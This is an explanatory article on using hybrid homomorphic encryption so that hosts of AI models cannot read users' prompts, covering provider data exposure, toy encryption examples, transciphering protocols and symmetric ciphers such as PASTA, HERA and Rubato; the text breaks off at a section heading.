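# Hybrid homomorphic encryption for private queries to hosted AI models

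## What would it take for an operator not to see the prompt?

Hybrid homomorphic encryption (HHE) lets a remote computer work on data that it cannot read. The user's device encrypts the data with a symmetric cipher, which is fast and uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The server then converts the result, still without reading it, into a homomorphic encryption (HE) ciphertext. HE lets the server compute on ciphertexts and produce an encrypted answer that only the user's device can decrypt. Cryptographers proposed the hybrid form because HE alone puts a heavy load on the device and its network connection. For AI models that run on a company's servers, HHE might let people send prompts and receive answers without the company seeing either.

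The client is the user's device and software, which encrypt the prompt and decrypt the answer. The operator is the company that hosts the model and runs the server. At present the operator can read both the prompt and the answer, and following one prompt through the system shows why.

### The path of a prompt

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the client encrypts it with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS protects the question from eavesdroppers only while it travels to the provider. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that Cloudflare, a contractor, removes this encryption from requests to OpenAI's US and EU addresses within the chosen region. The model then needs the unencrypted prompt because an ordinary neural network computes directly on the numbers that represent the words. The provider often keeps a copy too. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring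 logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or third parties from harm.

Some business customers can get an exemption called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as a promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The prompt still arrives in readable form, so the customer relies on the operator's conduct. Even with zero retention, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for manual review if a classifier flags it as possible child sexual abuse material. The company also reserves the right to withdraw the exemption from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them.

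The operator is one party that might read a prompt the user meant only for the model. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Although the purpose is ordinary product improvement, every reviewer is an insider who could copy the conversations.

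Thieves can also take prompts from providers. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment that put canary tokens (fake secrets that reveal when someone has taken them) into two million AI prompts. The tokens exposed three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and cases in which zero-retention settings had no effect. The last finding matters for the exemption described above, because a customer cannot normally check whether a provider is honoring it. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a leak at 302.ai, a service that gives access to many AI models, had exposed files including private chats and business documents.

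Courts can also force the disclosure of logs. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations with Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed. The judge allowed only narrow redactions, including advice on making explosives and other weapons. She or he also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the US law against disclosing users' electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. If OpenAI had held no readable logs, it would have had nothing to release, and the victims' families, who are suing the company for negligence, would have lacked a central piece of their evidence.

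The curious operator, the insider, the thief and the court can read the prompt only because the operator's machines hold it in readable form. If those machines held only ciphertext and the key never left the client, all four would get only ciphertext. The usual formal model, the semi-honest server, assumes that the operator follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn whatever it can from the data it handles.

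This protection does not cover the user's own device. A Washington Post review, which appeared in the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, found a dozen court cases over two years whose public records cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, the police or an opposing party had found the transcripts on the user's device, where encryption between client and operator would not have protected them.

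Messaging apps already use end-to-end encryption to stop their operators from reading messages, since only the devices at either end hold the keys. But a messaging operator only has to pass the ciphertext along. As Kun (2026) pointed out in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, a provider that cannot read the data also cannot offer features that depend on it, such as spam detection. A hosted model has the same problem, because it computes its answer from the prompt. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, list four solutions. Users can run the model on their own devices, if the developer releases it and their hardware can run it. The operator can run it inside secure hardware that is meant to prevent the operator from seeing the data. Several parties can compute the answer jointly by exchanging messages,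 though this creates heavy network traffic. Finally, the server can compute on ciphertext.

### Computing without the key

Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed computing on ciphertexts in 1978, a year after the RSA cryptosystem appeared. Basic RSA already allows multiplication, because the product of two ciphertexts is a ciphertext of the product of the messages. It cannot add, however, and later systems that could add could not also multiply without limit. A general method needs both, because additions and multiplications on bits are enough to build any digital circuit. For three decades nobody knew whether such a method existed. Craig Gentry described the first plausible one in 2009, based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). An early implementation took about half an hour per operation on a single bit, and the schemes now in use are many orders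 of magnitude faster.

Gentry's scheme was the first fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), meaning that it supports computations of any length. Abdinasibfar, Nuoskala and Michalas, in *The HHE Land*, a survey of hybrid schemes, define homomorphic encryption by four algorithms. KeyGen produces three keys. The client keeps the secret key, which decrypts. Anyone may have the public key, which encrypts. The server receives the evaluation key (in practice often a set of keys), which it needs in order to compute but which does not let it decrypt. Enc turns a message m into a ciphertext with the public key pk. Eval takes the evaluation key evk, a function f and some ciphertexts, and returns a new ciphertext. Dec opens a ciphertext with the secret key sk. The scheme is correct if, except with negligible probability,

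Dec(sk, Eval(evk, f, Enc(pk, m₁), …, Enc(pk, mₙ))) = f(m₁, …, mₙ).

For a private query, m₁ to mₙ would be the numbers that encode the prompt and f would be the model.

A toy scheme with small numbers, simplified from a standard scheme called BGV, shows how this works. The messages are single digits, all arithmetic takes remainders on division by 10,001, and the secret key is s = 57. To encrypt the digit 3, the client first adds noise, a small random multiple of ten. If the noise is 20, the result is 23. The client then picks a random number, say 1,300, and computes 23 − 1,300 × 57, which leaves the remainder 5,931. The ciphertext is the pair (5,931, 1,300). To decrypt, the client adds the first number to 57 times the second, takes the remainder, which is 23, and reads off the last digit. The digit 2, with noise 10 and the random number 2,718, becomes (5,102, 2,718) in the same way.

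A server without the key can add the two pairs position by position. To multiply them it treats each pair (c₁, c₂) as the expression c₁ + c₂s and multiplies out:

(c₁ + c₂s)(d₁ + d₂s) = c₁d₁ + (c₁d₂ + c₂d₁)s + c₂d₂s².

It does not know s, but it can compute the three coefficients.

| Content | Ciphertext | Remainder on decryption | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (5,931, 1,300) | 23 | 3 |
| 2 | (5,102, 2,718) | 12 | 2 |
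| 3 + 2 | (1,032, 4,018) | 35 | 5 |
| 3 × 2 | (6,937, 783, 3,047) | 276 | 6 |

Multiplying two ciphertexts of two parts each produces one with three parts, and the client needs s² as well as s to decrypt it. Without a further step, ciphertexts would grow with every multiplication. The server therefore uses the evaluation key, which contains an encrypted form of s², to reduce the three parts to two. This step is called relinearisation. The public key amounts to an encryption of zero, and anyone can encrypt a message by scaling it, adding fresh noise and then adding the message.

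The toy scheme is not secure, because an attacker could try all 10,001 possible keys in an instant. Real schemes use a polynomial with thousands of coefficients where the toy uses a single number. Jeremy Kun is a Google engineer who works on HEIR, a compiler that turns ordinary programs into programs that run on encrypted data. He writes in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026) that, unless someone breaks the cryptography, the computer running the program gets not even one bit of information about inputs, outputs or intermediate values.

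### Why multiplication is the expensive step

The security depends on the noise. Without it, an attacker who guessed one message correctly could solve a single equation for the key s. The noise makes finding the key, from any number of ciphertexts, a case of the learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard at the sizes they use.

Noise grows as the server computes. In the toy example, adding 23 and 12 gave 35, while multiplying them gave 276. If the server multiplies the encrypted 6 by itself, the hidden value becomes 276² = 76,176. That exceeds 10,001 and wraps round to 6,169, so the client reads the digit 9 when the right answer is 6 (the last digit of 36). The client gets no warning that the result is wrong. Additions can also use up the room for noise, but only slowly, while multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies their noise.

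The multiplicative depth of a computation, which is its longest chain of successive multiplications, therefore matters more than its total number of multiplications. Computing the eighth power of x by repeatedly multiplying by x has a depth of seven. Squaring three times gives the same result at a depth of three. Much of the skill in this field lies in rearranging computations to reduce their depth.

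BGV increases the available depth through modulus switching. Suppose the modulus (10,001 in the toy example) is 2²⁰⁰ and the noise in a fresh ciphertext is about 2²⁰. Each multiplication roughly squares the noise, so three in a row would raise it to 2⁴⁰, 2⁸⁰ and 2¹⁶⁰, and a fourth would overflow the modulus. If the server instead scales the ciphertext down by 2²⁰ after each multiplication, the noise returns to about 2²⁰ while the modulus shrinks to 2¹⁸⁰, then 2¹⁶⁰, and so on. This allows eight multiplications in a row instead of three, ignoring the small amount of noise that scaling adds. Each step down is called a level, and a ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels.

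When the noise budget runs out, the server must refresh the ciphertext, which is called bootstrapping. This was the central idea of Gentry's construction. Decryption is itself a computation, so the server can run it homomorphically, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message with less noise, without exposing the message. (The hybrid scheme similarly runs the symmetric cipher's decryption homomorphically.) Lim and colleagues report that bootstrapping is extremely computationally demanding and often takes up most of the running time for language models, because such models are deep. Language models also contain functions, such as the softmax that turns scores into proportions, that a server limited to addition and multiplication can only approximate with polynomials. Evaluating these polynomials uses up levels quickly.

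Packing puts a whole vector of values into separate slots of one ciphertext, so a single homomorphic addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. To combine values in different slots, the server must rotate the vector. To sum eight slots, for example, it rotates by four and adds, then does the same with rotations of two and one. Lim and colleagues rank rotations and multiplications of one ciphertext by another as the most compute-intensive operations after bootstrapping, so a good data layout saves a lot of time. The operator knows its own model weights, so it can multiply an encrypted prompt by unencrypted weights and avoid multiplying two ciphertexts.

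Four scheme families recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in what they compute on. BGV computes exactly on vectors of integers, using remainders as in the toy example. BFV does the same, but keeps one modulus throughout and stores the message in the highest digits, away from the noise. CKKS computes approximately on vectors of real or complex numbers, and is the usual choice for neural networks because they tolerate small errors. TFHE computes on single bits and small integers. It bootstraps so routinely that depth hardly constrains it, but it packs values into ciphertexts less efficiently.

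### What it costs to send, and what it costs to compute

Even in the toy, one digit turned into two numbers of about four digits each. The ratio of a ciphertext's size to the size of the data in it is called the ciphertext expansion, and at real parameters it depends heavily on how full the ciphertext is. A CKKS ciphertext with room for about 32,000 values, the capacity Kun mentions, consists of two polynomials with about 65,000 coefficients each. If each coefficient takes 400 bits, a plausible figure for a computation of moderate depth, the ciphertext is about 6.5 megabytes. Filled with four-byte numbers, it is 50 times as large as its contents. But Kun's smallest demonstration, a credit card fraud detector, takes an input of only 82 numbers, or 328 bytes, and a ciphertext of this size would be about 20,000 times as large as that input. At an upload speed of one megabit per second, the plain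 numbers would take about three milliseconds to send and the ciphertext close to a minute.

Sending bulky ciphertexts is little trouble for a desktop computer with good broadband, but it is a burden for a sensor, a watch or a phone at the edge of coverage, and every transmitted bit also drains a battery. These devices also have to encrypt the data, which means doing arithmetic on those long polynomials. In Kun's run of the fraud detector, encrypting the input took 19 milliseconds, nearly 40 times as long as running the whole model on unencrypted data. Kun's timings leave out the evaluation keys, which each user also has to upload once. Abdinasibfar and colleagues observe that earlier work tended to overlook such burdens by assuming a cloud provider with unlimited resources, and that storing bulky ciphertexts costs money even where computing power is plentiful.

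The operator bears the computing load, which has little to do with the communication network. The fraud detector is a neural network of three small layers that needs no bootstrapping. Kun measured about 2 seconds for one encrypted evaluation on a single processor thread, against 0.5 milliseconds unencrypted, a slowdown of roughly 4,000 times. Larger models took longer. A recommender took 5 minutes and a ten-layer network for detecting a spoken trigger word took 20 minutes, with memory needs of 60 to 90 gibibytes. Better hardware narrows the gap considerably. Kun's colleagues reported about half a second for the recommender on one graphics processor, against 10 milliseconds for the unencrypted version, a slowdown of about 50 times. That comparison somewhat understates the slowdown, since the unencrypted version ran on an ordinary processor.

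Upload time and the server's computing time are separate problems, and reducing one can increase the other. A phone that needs a minute to upload its question still needs that minute if the server gets faster. Hybrid encryption aims to make the upload smaller. According to Abdinasibfar and colleagues, it reduces bandwidth, the client's work and the server's storage, but it adds computation on the server, where homomorphic encryption was already slow.

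## How does hybrid encryption divide the work between client and server?

The hybrid split comes from *Can Homomorphic Encryption be Practical?* (Naehrig, Lauter and Vaikuntanathan, 2011), which proposed it as a remedy for large homomorphic ciphertexts. The client encrypts its symmetric key K homomorphically and uploads the result once. It then encrypts each piece of data with AES, a widely used symmetric cipher, and sends only the AES ciphertext, which is about as long as the data.

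A server cannot compute on AES ciphertexts, but it can run AES decryption homomorphically, as bootstrapping does with the homomorphic scheme's own decryption. The server first encrypts the AES ciphertext under the homomorphic scheme, which requires no secret, so the message has an inner AES layer and an outer homomorphic layer. It then runs AES decryption with the encrypted K, which removes only the AES layer. The result is a homomorphic encryption of the message, much as if the client had sent one.

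This conversion step is called transciphering, a term that Abdinasibfar and colleagues trace to the designers of the FiLIP cipher. Some papers call the step decompression. Others, including *A Survey on Transciphering and Symmetric Ciphers for Homomorphic Encryption* (Thakur, Karmakar and colleagues, 2024), use "transciphering" for the whole hybrid scheme.

### Five algorithms and two secrets

*GuardML* (Frimpong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents two protocols for running small models on encrypted data. It defines HHE by five algorithms. When a client queries a server's model, the client and server divide these algorithms as follows.

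| Algorithm | Who runs it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyGen | Client | Security level | Public key pk, secret key sk, evaluation key evk |
| Enc | Client | pk, message m | Symmetric key K, its homomorphic encryption c_K, symmetric ciphertext c |
| Decomp | Server | evk, c_K, c | Homomorphic ciphertext c′ of m |
| Eval | Server | evk, function f, c′ | Homomorphic ciphertext of f(m) |
| Dec | Client | sk, the result of Eval | f(m) |

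The server receives evk, c_K and c, and derives two more ciphertexts from them. The client keeps sk and K. Either one would be enough to read the message, because K opens c directly and sk opens c_K, which contains K. The client therefore has two secrets to guard, where plain HE has one. The correctness condition is the one for plain HE with Decomp added:

Dec(sk, Eval(evk, f, Decomp(evk, c_K, c))) = f(m).

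Taken literally, the definition of Enc creates a new symmetric key K for every message, but the saving depends on using one key for many messages. Abdinasibfar and colleagues add a sixth algorithm, Encap, to create and encrypt K, so that Enc only encrypts messages. They argue that an earlier, muddled definition of Enc made a proper security analysis impossible.

Ordinary hybrid encryption also encrypts a short symmetric key with a slow public-key scheme and the bulk of the data with a fast cipher, but the recipient decrypts the key, whereas the server in HHE uses it in encrypted form. Canteaut, Carpov and colleagues note in *Stream ciphers* that the standard security result for hybrid encryption still applies. If the homomorphic scheme and the cipher each hide messages from an attacker who can obtain encryptions of texts of their choice, the combination does too.

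In both Decomp and Eval, the server evaluates a function on homomorphic ciphertexts. The function is the cipher's decryption in Decomp and the model in Eval. After Decomp, the server is in roughly the same position as if the client had used plain HE. In *Transieve*, a Delft master's thesis, Ras (2026) relies on this separation to compare hybrid systems, treating the application, the cipher and the homomorphic scheme as three layers that an experimenter can swap independently.

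The hybrid split does not let the server run any model that it could not already run on ordinary homomorphic ciphertexts. If anything, the limit on network depth is tighter, because decrypting the cipher uses some of the noise budget before the model starts. The operator then has to choose larger parameters or bootstrap.

### One query in numbers

In a small example of the exchange, all arithmetic is modulo 17, and Enc(x) is a homomorphic encryption of x. The client has the symmetric key K = 12. During setup, the client sends the server Enc(12) and the evaluation key.

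Most ciphers designed for HHE are stream ciphers. They turn the key and a nonce (a public number used only once) into a keystream, which the client adds to the message. Suppose the keystream for nonce N is (K + N)². With N = 8, this gives 20² = 400, which leaves the remainder 9. To encrypt the message m = 5, the client computes c = 5 + 9 = 14 and sends it with the nonce.

| Step | What the server can read | What it holds in encrypted form |
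|---|---|---|
| Setup | Nothing about the key | K = 12 |
| Compute the keystream | Nonce 8 | (12 + 8)² = 9 |
| Receive the message | c = 14 | 9, as before |
| Subtract the keystream | c = 14 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Run the model, 2m + 1 | The model's weights, 2 and 1 | 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 |

The server returns Enc(11), and the client decrypts it to get 11. The server has applied its model to the number 5 with access only to 8, 14 and its own weights.

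To subtract an encrypted 9 from a readable 14, the server first writes the 14 as the pair (14, 0). In the earlier toy scheme, decryption computes c₁ + c₂s, so this pair decrypts to 14 under any key. Cryptographers call this a trivial encryption. It hides nothing, but the 14 was already public.

An observer who sees the number 14 should learn nothing about the message. Every message from 0 to 16 has exactly one keystream value that would turn it into 14, so an observer who cannot predict the keystream cannot rule out any of them. The toy cipher is weaker because a square can leave only nine different remainders on division by 17, which would let an observer rule out eight of the messages. A real cipher must make its keystream look random while using few successive multiplications, and these two requirements conflict.

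The example also uses 17 as the modulus for both the cipher and the model, so the server doesn't need to change it. Dobraunig, Grassi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pasta* that in BFV and BGV the server cannot change the message modulus without the secret key or bootstrapping. A cipher that works on single bits therefore forces the model to work on single bits too, which makes the circuits for ordinary integer arithmetic much deeper.

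### Preparing the keystream before the message arrives

The squaring was the only multiplication of two ciphertexts in the example, and it did not use the message. The server needed only Enc(12) and the nonce to compute it. If both sides agree on the nonces beforehand, for instance by counting up from zero, the server can compute Enc(9) before the user types anything. When 14 arrives, the server only has to do a subtraction, which is quick and adds almost no noise.

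Canteaut and colleagues call these the offline and online phases, and chose stream ciphers for HHE because they allow this split. If the client instead encrypted the message directly with a block cipher such as AES, the server could not start decrypting until the ciphertext arrived.

AES can also produce a keystream, in counter mode. The client encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with AES, and combines the results with the message. Tanis (2026) built a protocol of this kind in *The AES-128 decryption circuit for transciphering in TFHE*, a Delft bachelor's thesis. At the start of a session, the server loads the encrypted key and evaluates the part of the AES circuit that depends only on the key. This part contains a fifth of the circuit's AND gates, which take the most computation because an AND of two bits is a multiplication. For each 128-bit block, the server then sets the counter, evaluates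 the rest of the circuit to get 128 encrypted keystream bits, and combines them with the ciphertext by XOR. Since XOR is addition modulo 2, this is the example above with 2 in place of 17. Tanis's server computes the keystream block by block, but a server could also compute it in advance, because only the final XOR depends on the data.

Preparing the keystream before the message arrives shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. The keystream depends on the user's key, so the server has to prepare it separately for each user. It also has to guess how much each user will need and store it as large homomorphic ciphertexts until the message arrives. An operator whose machines are idle at night might accept this, but one whose machines are always busy would gain little.

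### Why nonces must not repeat

With the same key and nonce, the cipher produces the same keystream. Suppose the client sends a second message, 12, and again uses nonce 8. The ciphertext is 12 + 9 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17. Without any key, the server can subtract the first ciphertext, 14, from 4 to get 7 modulo 17, which is the difference between the messages 12 and 5. If the server also knows or guesses that the first message was 5, it can work out that the keystream was 9 and read the second message.

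Prompts would be easy to attack this way because many applications wrap the user's words in a fixed template. Each known word in one prompt would reveal the keystream at that position, and therefore the text at the same position in the other prompt. Homomorphic encryption does not prevent this, because the leak is in the symmetric ciphertexts that the client sent.

The rule applies to the key and nonce as a pair, so Canteaut and colleagues can even allow a constant nonce in a construction where the client picks a new random key for each ciphertext. But the client must then upload a bulky homomorphic encryption of each new key. For short messages, keeping the key and advancing the nonce uses less bandwidth. Canteaut and colleagues offer this as an alternative, with both sides updating a shared state between transmissions. Both sides must then keep track of that state. A client that restores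 an old backup, or two devices that share a key, could easily reuse a nonce with the same key.

Encrypting by addition also lets an attacker change a message without knowing what it says. For example, changing 14 to 15 on the way to the server changes the message from 5 to 6. The GuardML protocols deal with this by having the user sign and timestamp each upload. Thakur and colleagues list several gaps in current transciphering systems, including the lack of authentication for the client's input and the lack of proof that the server's output is correct.

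### The answer does not shrink in the same way

The client sent the number 14 but gets back Enc(11), an ordinary homomorphic ciphertext. The server cannot convert this answer into a short symmetric ciphertext, which would reverse what it did with the question. It could add a fresh keystream value to the encrypted 11, but the sum would still be inside the homomorphic layer. The conversion works in only one direction because anyone can add that layer, but removing it requires the secret key.

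Naehrig and colleagues already noticed this problem and proposed that the server shrink the encrypted answer before sending it. A technique called dimension reduction converts the ciphertext into one with shorter polynomials and smaller coefficients. The new ciphertext contains the same message but does not support further computation, which is fine because the client only needs to decrypt it. In schemes with levels, some of this shrinking happens anyway, because each modulus switch makes the coefficients smaller. The encrypted answer is still larger than the answer itself, whereas the encrypted question is about the same size as the question.

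The hybrid split shrinks the upload, so it helps most when the client sends much more data than it receives. It suits a heart monitor that uploads hours of readings and gets back a single yes or no very well. It helps less when a user types one line to a chatbot and receives a page, because the upload is the smaller part of the traffic. It would help more if the prompt included a long document.

The client no longer encrypts each message homomorphically, but it still generates the homomorphic keys, uploads the evaluation key, homomorphically encrypts the symmetric key K once, and decrypts every answer.

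### Who can decrypt

So far the client has held the secret key, but the five algorithms don't require this. The two GuardML protocols give the key to different parties, so the privacy they offer differs.

In the two-party version, a cloud provider owns the model and a user supplies the data. The user runs KeyGen, keeps the secret key, and sends the provider the evaluation key, the encrypted symmetric key and the symmetric ciphertext. The provider transciphers the data, runs its model and returns the encrypted prediction. Only the user can decrypt the data or the prediction, and the provider does not have to reveal its model. A private chatbot would need this arrangement, with its operator as the provider.

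Frimpong and colleagues consider the two-party version unsuitable for collecting data from many users, because each user has separate homomorphic keys and the provider must store an evaluation key for every one. A chatbot operator would have the same storage burden. It would also lose some of today's efficiency, because it could not pack prompts from users with different keys into one ciphertext.

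The three-party version adds an analyst, who owns the model and wants to learn something from other people's data. The analyst runs KeyGen. Each user picks a symmetric key, encrypts the data with it, and encrypts that key with the analyst's public key. The cloud provider stores both ciphertexts. When the analyst wants a prediction, they send the provider the model's encrypted weights, so the provider sees neither the data nor the model. The provider transciphers the data, computes the prediction and sends it to the analyst, who decrypts it, while the user receives no result.

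This protects users only if the analyst and the provider do not collude. The provider holds every user's encrypted symmetric key, and the analyst holds the secret key that decrypts them. Together they could recover the symmetric keys and read all the raw data, even though the analyst is supposed to see only predictions. Frimpong and colleagues assume that the two will not collude. In *A Pervasive, Efficient and Private Future*, Nguyen, Budzys and colleagues (2024) offer a variant for cases where that assumption seems unsafe. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor in the provider's cloud, generates the homomorphic keys and keeps the secret one. It decrypts each prediction and re-encrypts it for the analyst, who never holds a key that can decrypt the users' data, but users have to trust the hardware.

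Users of a hosted model can't tell from the label "hybrid homomorphic encryption" whether the operator can read their prompts. They also need to know who ran KeyGen, because an operator that ran it can decrypt the symmetric key and read every prompt.

Some developers also use "hybrid" for a different kind of system, in which the client computes part of the neural network. The server runs some layers on ciphertexts and sends back an intermediate result. The client decrypts it, applies a function that is hard to compute under encryption, such as softmax, and returns a new ciphertext for the next layers. Such a system may not use a symmetric cipher for the data. The client also has to stay online and keep computing throughout the query, whereas in HHE it can disconnect after the upload and collect the answer later.

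## Which symmetric ciphers can be decrypted under encryption, and do they hold up?

In principle, a server can decrypt any cipher homomorphically. In practice the cost varies enormously, and AES is among the expensive ciphers.

AES with a 128-bit key encrypts 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte with an entry from a fixed table, called an S-box, then mixes the bytes and adds part of the key. Laptop processors have dedicated instructions for these rounds, so AES takes them very little time. A server that holds only ciphertexts can't look up an S-box entry, because the byte that selects it is encrypted, so it has to compute the entry from encrypted bits. The mixing needs only additions, but the S-box takes about four multiplications in a row, which gives the ten rounds a depth of about 40, compared with the depth of eight that a 200-bit modulus allowed in the earlier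 example of modulus switching.

Abdinasibfar and colleagues report that an early BGV implementation of AES took between 5 and 40 minutes per block, depending on how it arranged the data. In 2015, LowMC, the first cipher meant for homomorphic evaluation, reached 0.36 seconds per block in its designers' tests. LowMC's S-box turns three bits a, b and c into a + bc, a + b + ac and a + b + c + ab, so each round adds only one to the multiplicative depth, for a total of 14 over its 14 rounds.

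### Bits in the cipher, bits in the model

LowMC and most of the ciphers that followed it work on bits, so in BFV and BGV the model has to work on bits too. Dobraunig and colleagues measured the effect on running time with a tiny model, in which the server multiplies five encrypted 16-bit numbers by a 5 × 5 matrix and adds a vector. The table gives their times in seconds on one processor thread with SEAL, a BFV library.

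| Cipher | Works on | Transciphering | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowMC | bits | 2,703 | 1,202 |
| Rasta, six rounds | bits | 1,802 | 1,200 |
| FiLIP-1216 | bits | 6,619 | 245 |
| Agrasta | bits | 76 | 241 |
| PASTA-3 | integers | 9.3 | 0.2 |

The product takes only 25 integer multiplications, but on bits each one becomes a deep circuit of adders. The server used polynomials of the same length for Agrasta and PASTA-3, so their times for the product are directly comparable. The product took about 1,200 times as long with Agrasta, which works on bits. Part of that gap comes from SEAL, which can't pack bits and needs a separate ciphertext for each one. But in HElib, which can pack them, the whole task still ran 82 times faster with a version of PASTA than with Agrasta.

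Low depth alone does not make a cipher fast. FiLIP has the lowest depth of the five ciphers, at three, but its key has 16,384 bits and the server needs almost two hours to decrypt five numbers.

### Rasta: a new function for every block

Rasta, a cipher from 2018, introduced the idea behind most later designs, which is to change the encryption function for every block. An ordinary cipher needs many rounds because attackers can collect many messages encrypted with the same function and look for statistical patterns. Rasta uses each function only once, which leaves too little data for a statistical attack. The client and the server each feed the nonce and the block number into a public generator, which outputs pseudorandom matrices and vectors. The cipher multiplies the secret key by a matrix, adds a vector and applies a fixed nonlinear step called χ, which computes xᵢ + xᵢ₊₂(1 + xᵢ₊₁) from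 neighbouring bits. It repeats these steps for a few rounds, applies a final matrix and vector, and adds the key again to get the keystream.

The server knows the matrices, so multiplying by them doesn't add to the depth. Only χ multiplies encrypted values by each other, which adds one to the depth in each round. Rasta needs only five or six rounds. With so few, the keystream bits are low-degree polynomials in the key bits, and an attacker might solve the resulting equations. To guard against this, Rasta uses a long key, of 525 bits for five rounds or 351 for six. Agrasta, an aggressive variant by the same designers, has four rounds and a key of only 129 bits.

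### PASTA step by step

PASTA applies this idea to integers modulo a prime p of at least 17 bits, producing keystream in blocks. PASTA-3 has three rounds and a key of 256 numbers, while PASTA-4 has four rounds and a key of 64.

1. The state starts as the key, split into a left half x_L and a right half x_R of 128 numbers each.
2. The hash function SHAKE128, seeded with the nonce and the block number, supplies a fresh matrix M and vector c for each half. Each half x becomes Mx + c.
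3. The halves mix. The left half becomes 2x_L + x_R and the right half becomes x_L + 2x_R.
4. The Feistel S-box adds to each number the square of its left neighbour. Within each half, y₀ = x₀ and yᵢ = xᵢ + (xᵢ₋₁)² for all later positions.
5. The second round repeats steps 2 to 4 with new matrices and vectors. The third does too, but replaces the Feistel S-box with the cube S-box, yᵢ = xᵢ³.
6. After steps 2 and 3 once more, the cipher discards the right half. The left half is the keystream, which the client adds to 128 numbers of the message.

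Both S-boxes are reversible, so they lose no information about the key. With p = 17, for example, the Feistel S-box turns (3, 5, 2) into (3, 14, 10), because 5 + 3² = 14 and 2 + 5² = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. Working from the left reverses this, since 14 − 3² = 5 and then 10 − 5² = −15, which is 2 modulo 17. Cubing is reversible only if p − 1 is not a multiple of three, so PASTA excludes primes that fail this condition. Modulo 7, for instance, 1 and 2 both have the cube 1.

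Squaring adds one to the depth and cubing adds two, so PASTA-3 has a depth of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and PASTA-4 a depth of 5. The whole state fits into one packed ciphertext, so one homomorphic multiplication squares all 256 numbers at once, and PASTA-3 needs only four multiplications of one ciphertext by another. The server spends most of its time on the matrices, each of which takes 128 multiplications by known numbers as well as rotations. The designers split the state to reduce this work. BFV and BGV ciphertexts have two rows of slots, so the server can process both halves in parallel, with about half the work of a single 256 × 256 matrix.

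### Real numbers: HERA and Rubato

PASTA computes on exact integers, whereas most encrypted neural networks use CKKS and approximate real numbers. A cipher that worked directly on real numbers would be insecure. Cho, Ha and colleagues explain in *Transciphering Framework for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* that its ciphertexts would be a smooth function of the key. An attacker who knew some messages could guess a key, measure how far the resulting ciphertexts were from the true ones, and gradually adjust the guess to shrink the error, as in training a neural network. Modular arithmetic blocks this attack because values wrap round, so an almost correct key doesn't give an almost correct ciphertext.

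Their solution is to evaluate the cipher in BFV and then convert the result to CKKS. The two schemes can share keys and use the same kind of ciphertext, but they store messages differently. The conversion has four steps.

1. The client multiplies each real number by a scaling factor, rounds the result to an integer and adds the keystream. With a factor of 1,000, for example, 0.7314 becomes 731.
2. The server computes the keystream in BFV, which it can do before the message arrives. The keystream is then in the slots of a packed ciphertext, and the server moves it into the coefficients of the underlying polynomial.
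3. When the message arrives, the server writes the symmetric ciphertext into the coefficients of another polynomial and subtracts the encrypted keystream. This leaves a BFV encryption of the scaled message.
4. The server runs CKKS bootstrapping without its final stage. This moves the message from the coefficients into CKKS slots and provides fresh levels for the model.

The fourth step takes nearly as much computation as a full bootstrapping, although a deep model would soon need one anyway. It also limits precision, because CKKS can't compute remainders exactly and approximates them with a sine curve. The approximation is accurate only if the message is small compared with the modulus. In the designers' tests, a modulus about 1,000 times the scaling factor gave about 19 bits of precision, and one 64 times the factor gave about 11. Because the modulus must be much larger than the message,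 the client's ciphertexts are 1.23 to 1.54 times as long as the data.

Cho and colleagues designed HERA for this purpose. It works on a 4 × 4 grid of numbers that starts with the constants 1 to 16. HERA uses the same simple mixing step every time and randomises the key instead. In each round, it multiplies every number of the key by a fresh public random number and adds the product to the grid. Its nonlinear step is cubing, so the five rounds needed for 128-bit security have a depth of 10. In the designers' tests, the fixed mixing step took 24 milliseconds under encryption, compared with 4 seconds for fresh random matrices.

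The client also has less randomness to generate, so it encrypts faster. On a laptop, Abdinasibfar and colleagues encrypted 128 numbers in under 0.1 milliseconds with HERA, while PASTA-3 took 36 to 49 milliseconds.

*Rubato* (Ha, Kim and colleagues) cuts the depth further by having the client add small random errors to the keystream. The server never removes these errors, so they end up in the last digits of the message, where CKKS adds its own errors. But they make an attacker's equations much harder to solve. If each error is an integer from −4 to 4, the attacker has nine possible equations for every keystream value and does not know which is right. Multiplying all nine together gives an equation that always holds, but its degree is nine times as high.

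Rubato therefore needs only two rounds of squaring for blocks of 64 numbers, or five for blocks of 16. Ha and colleagues report that its throughput is 32 percent higher than HERA's on the server and 23 percent higher on the client, while its ciphertexts are 1.6 percent longer. The errors make Rubato unsuitable for data that must arrive unchanged.

### Elisabeth and other ciphers for TFHE

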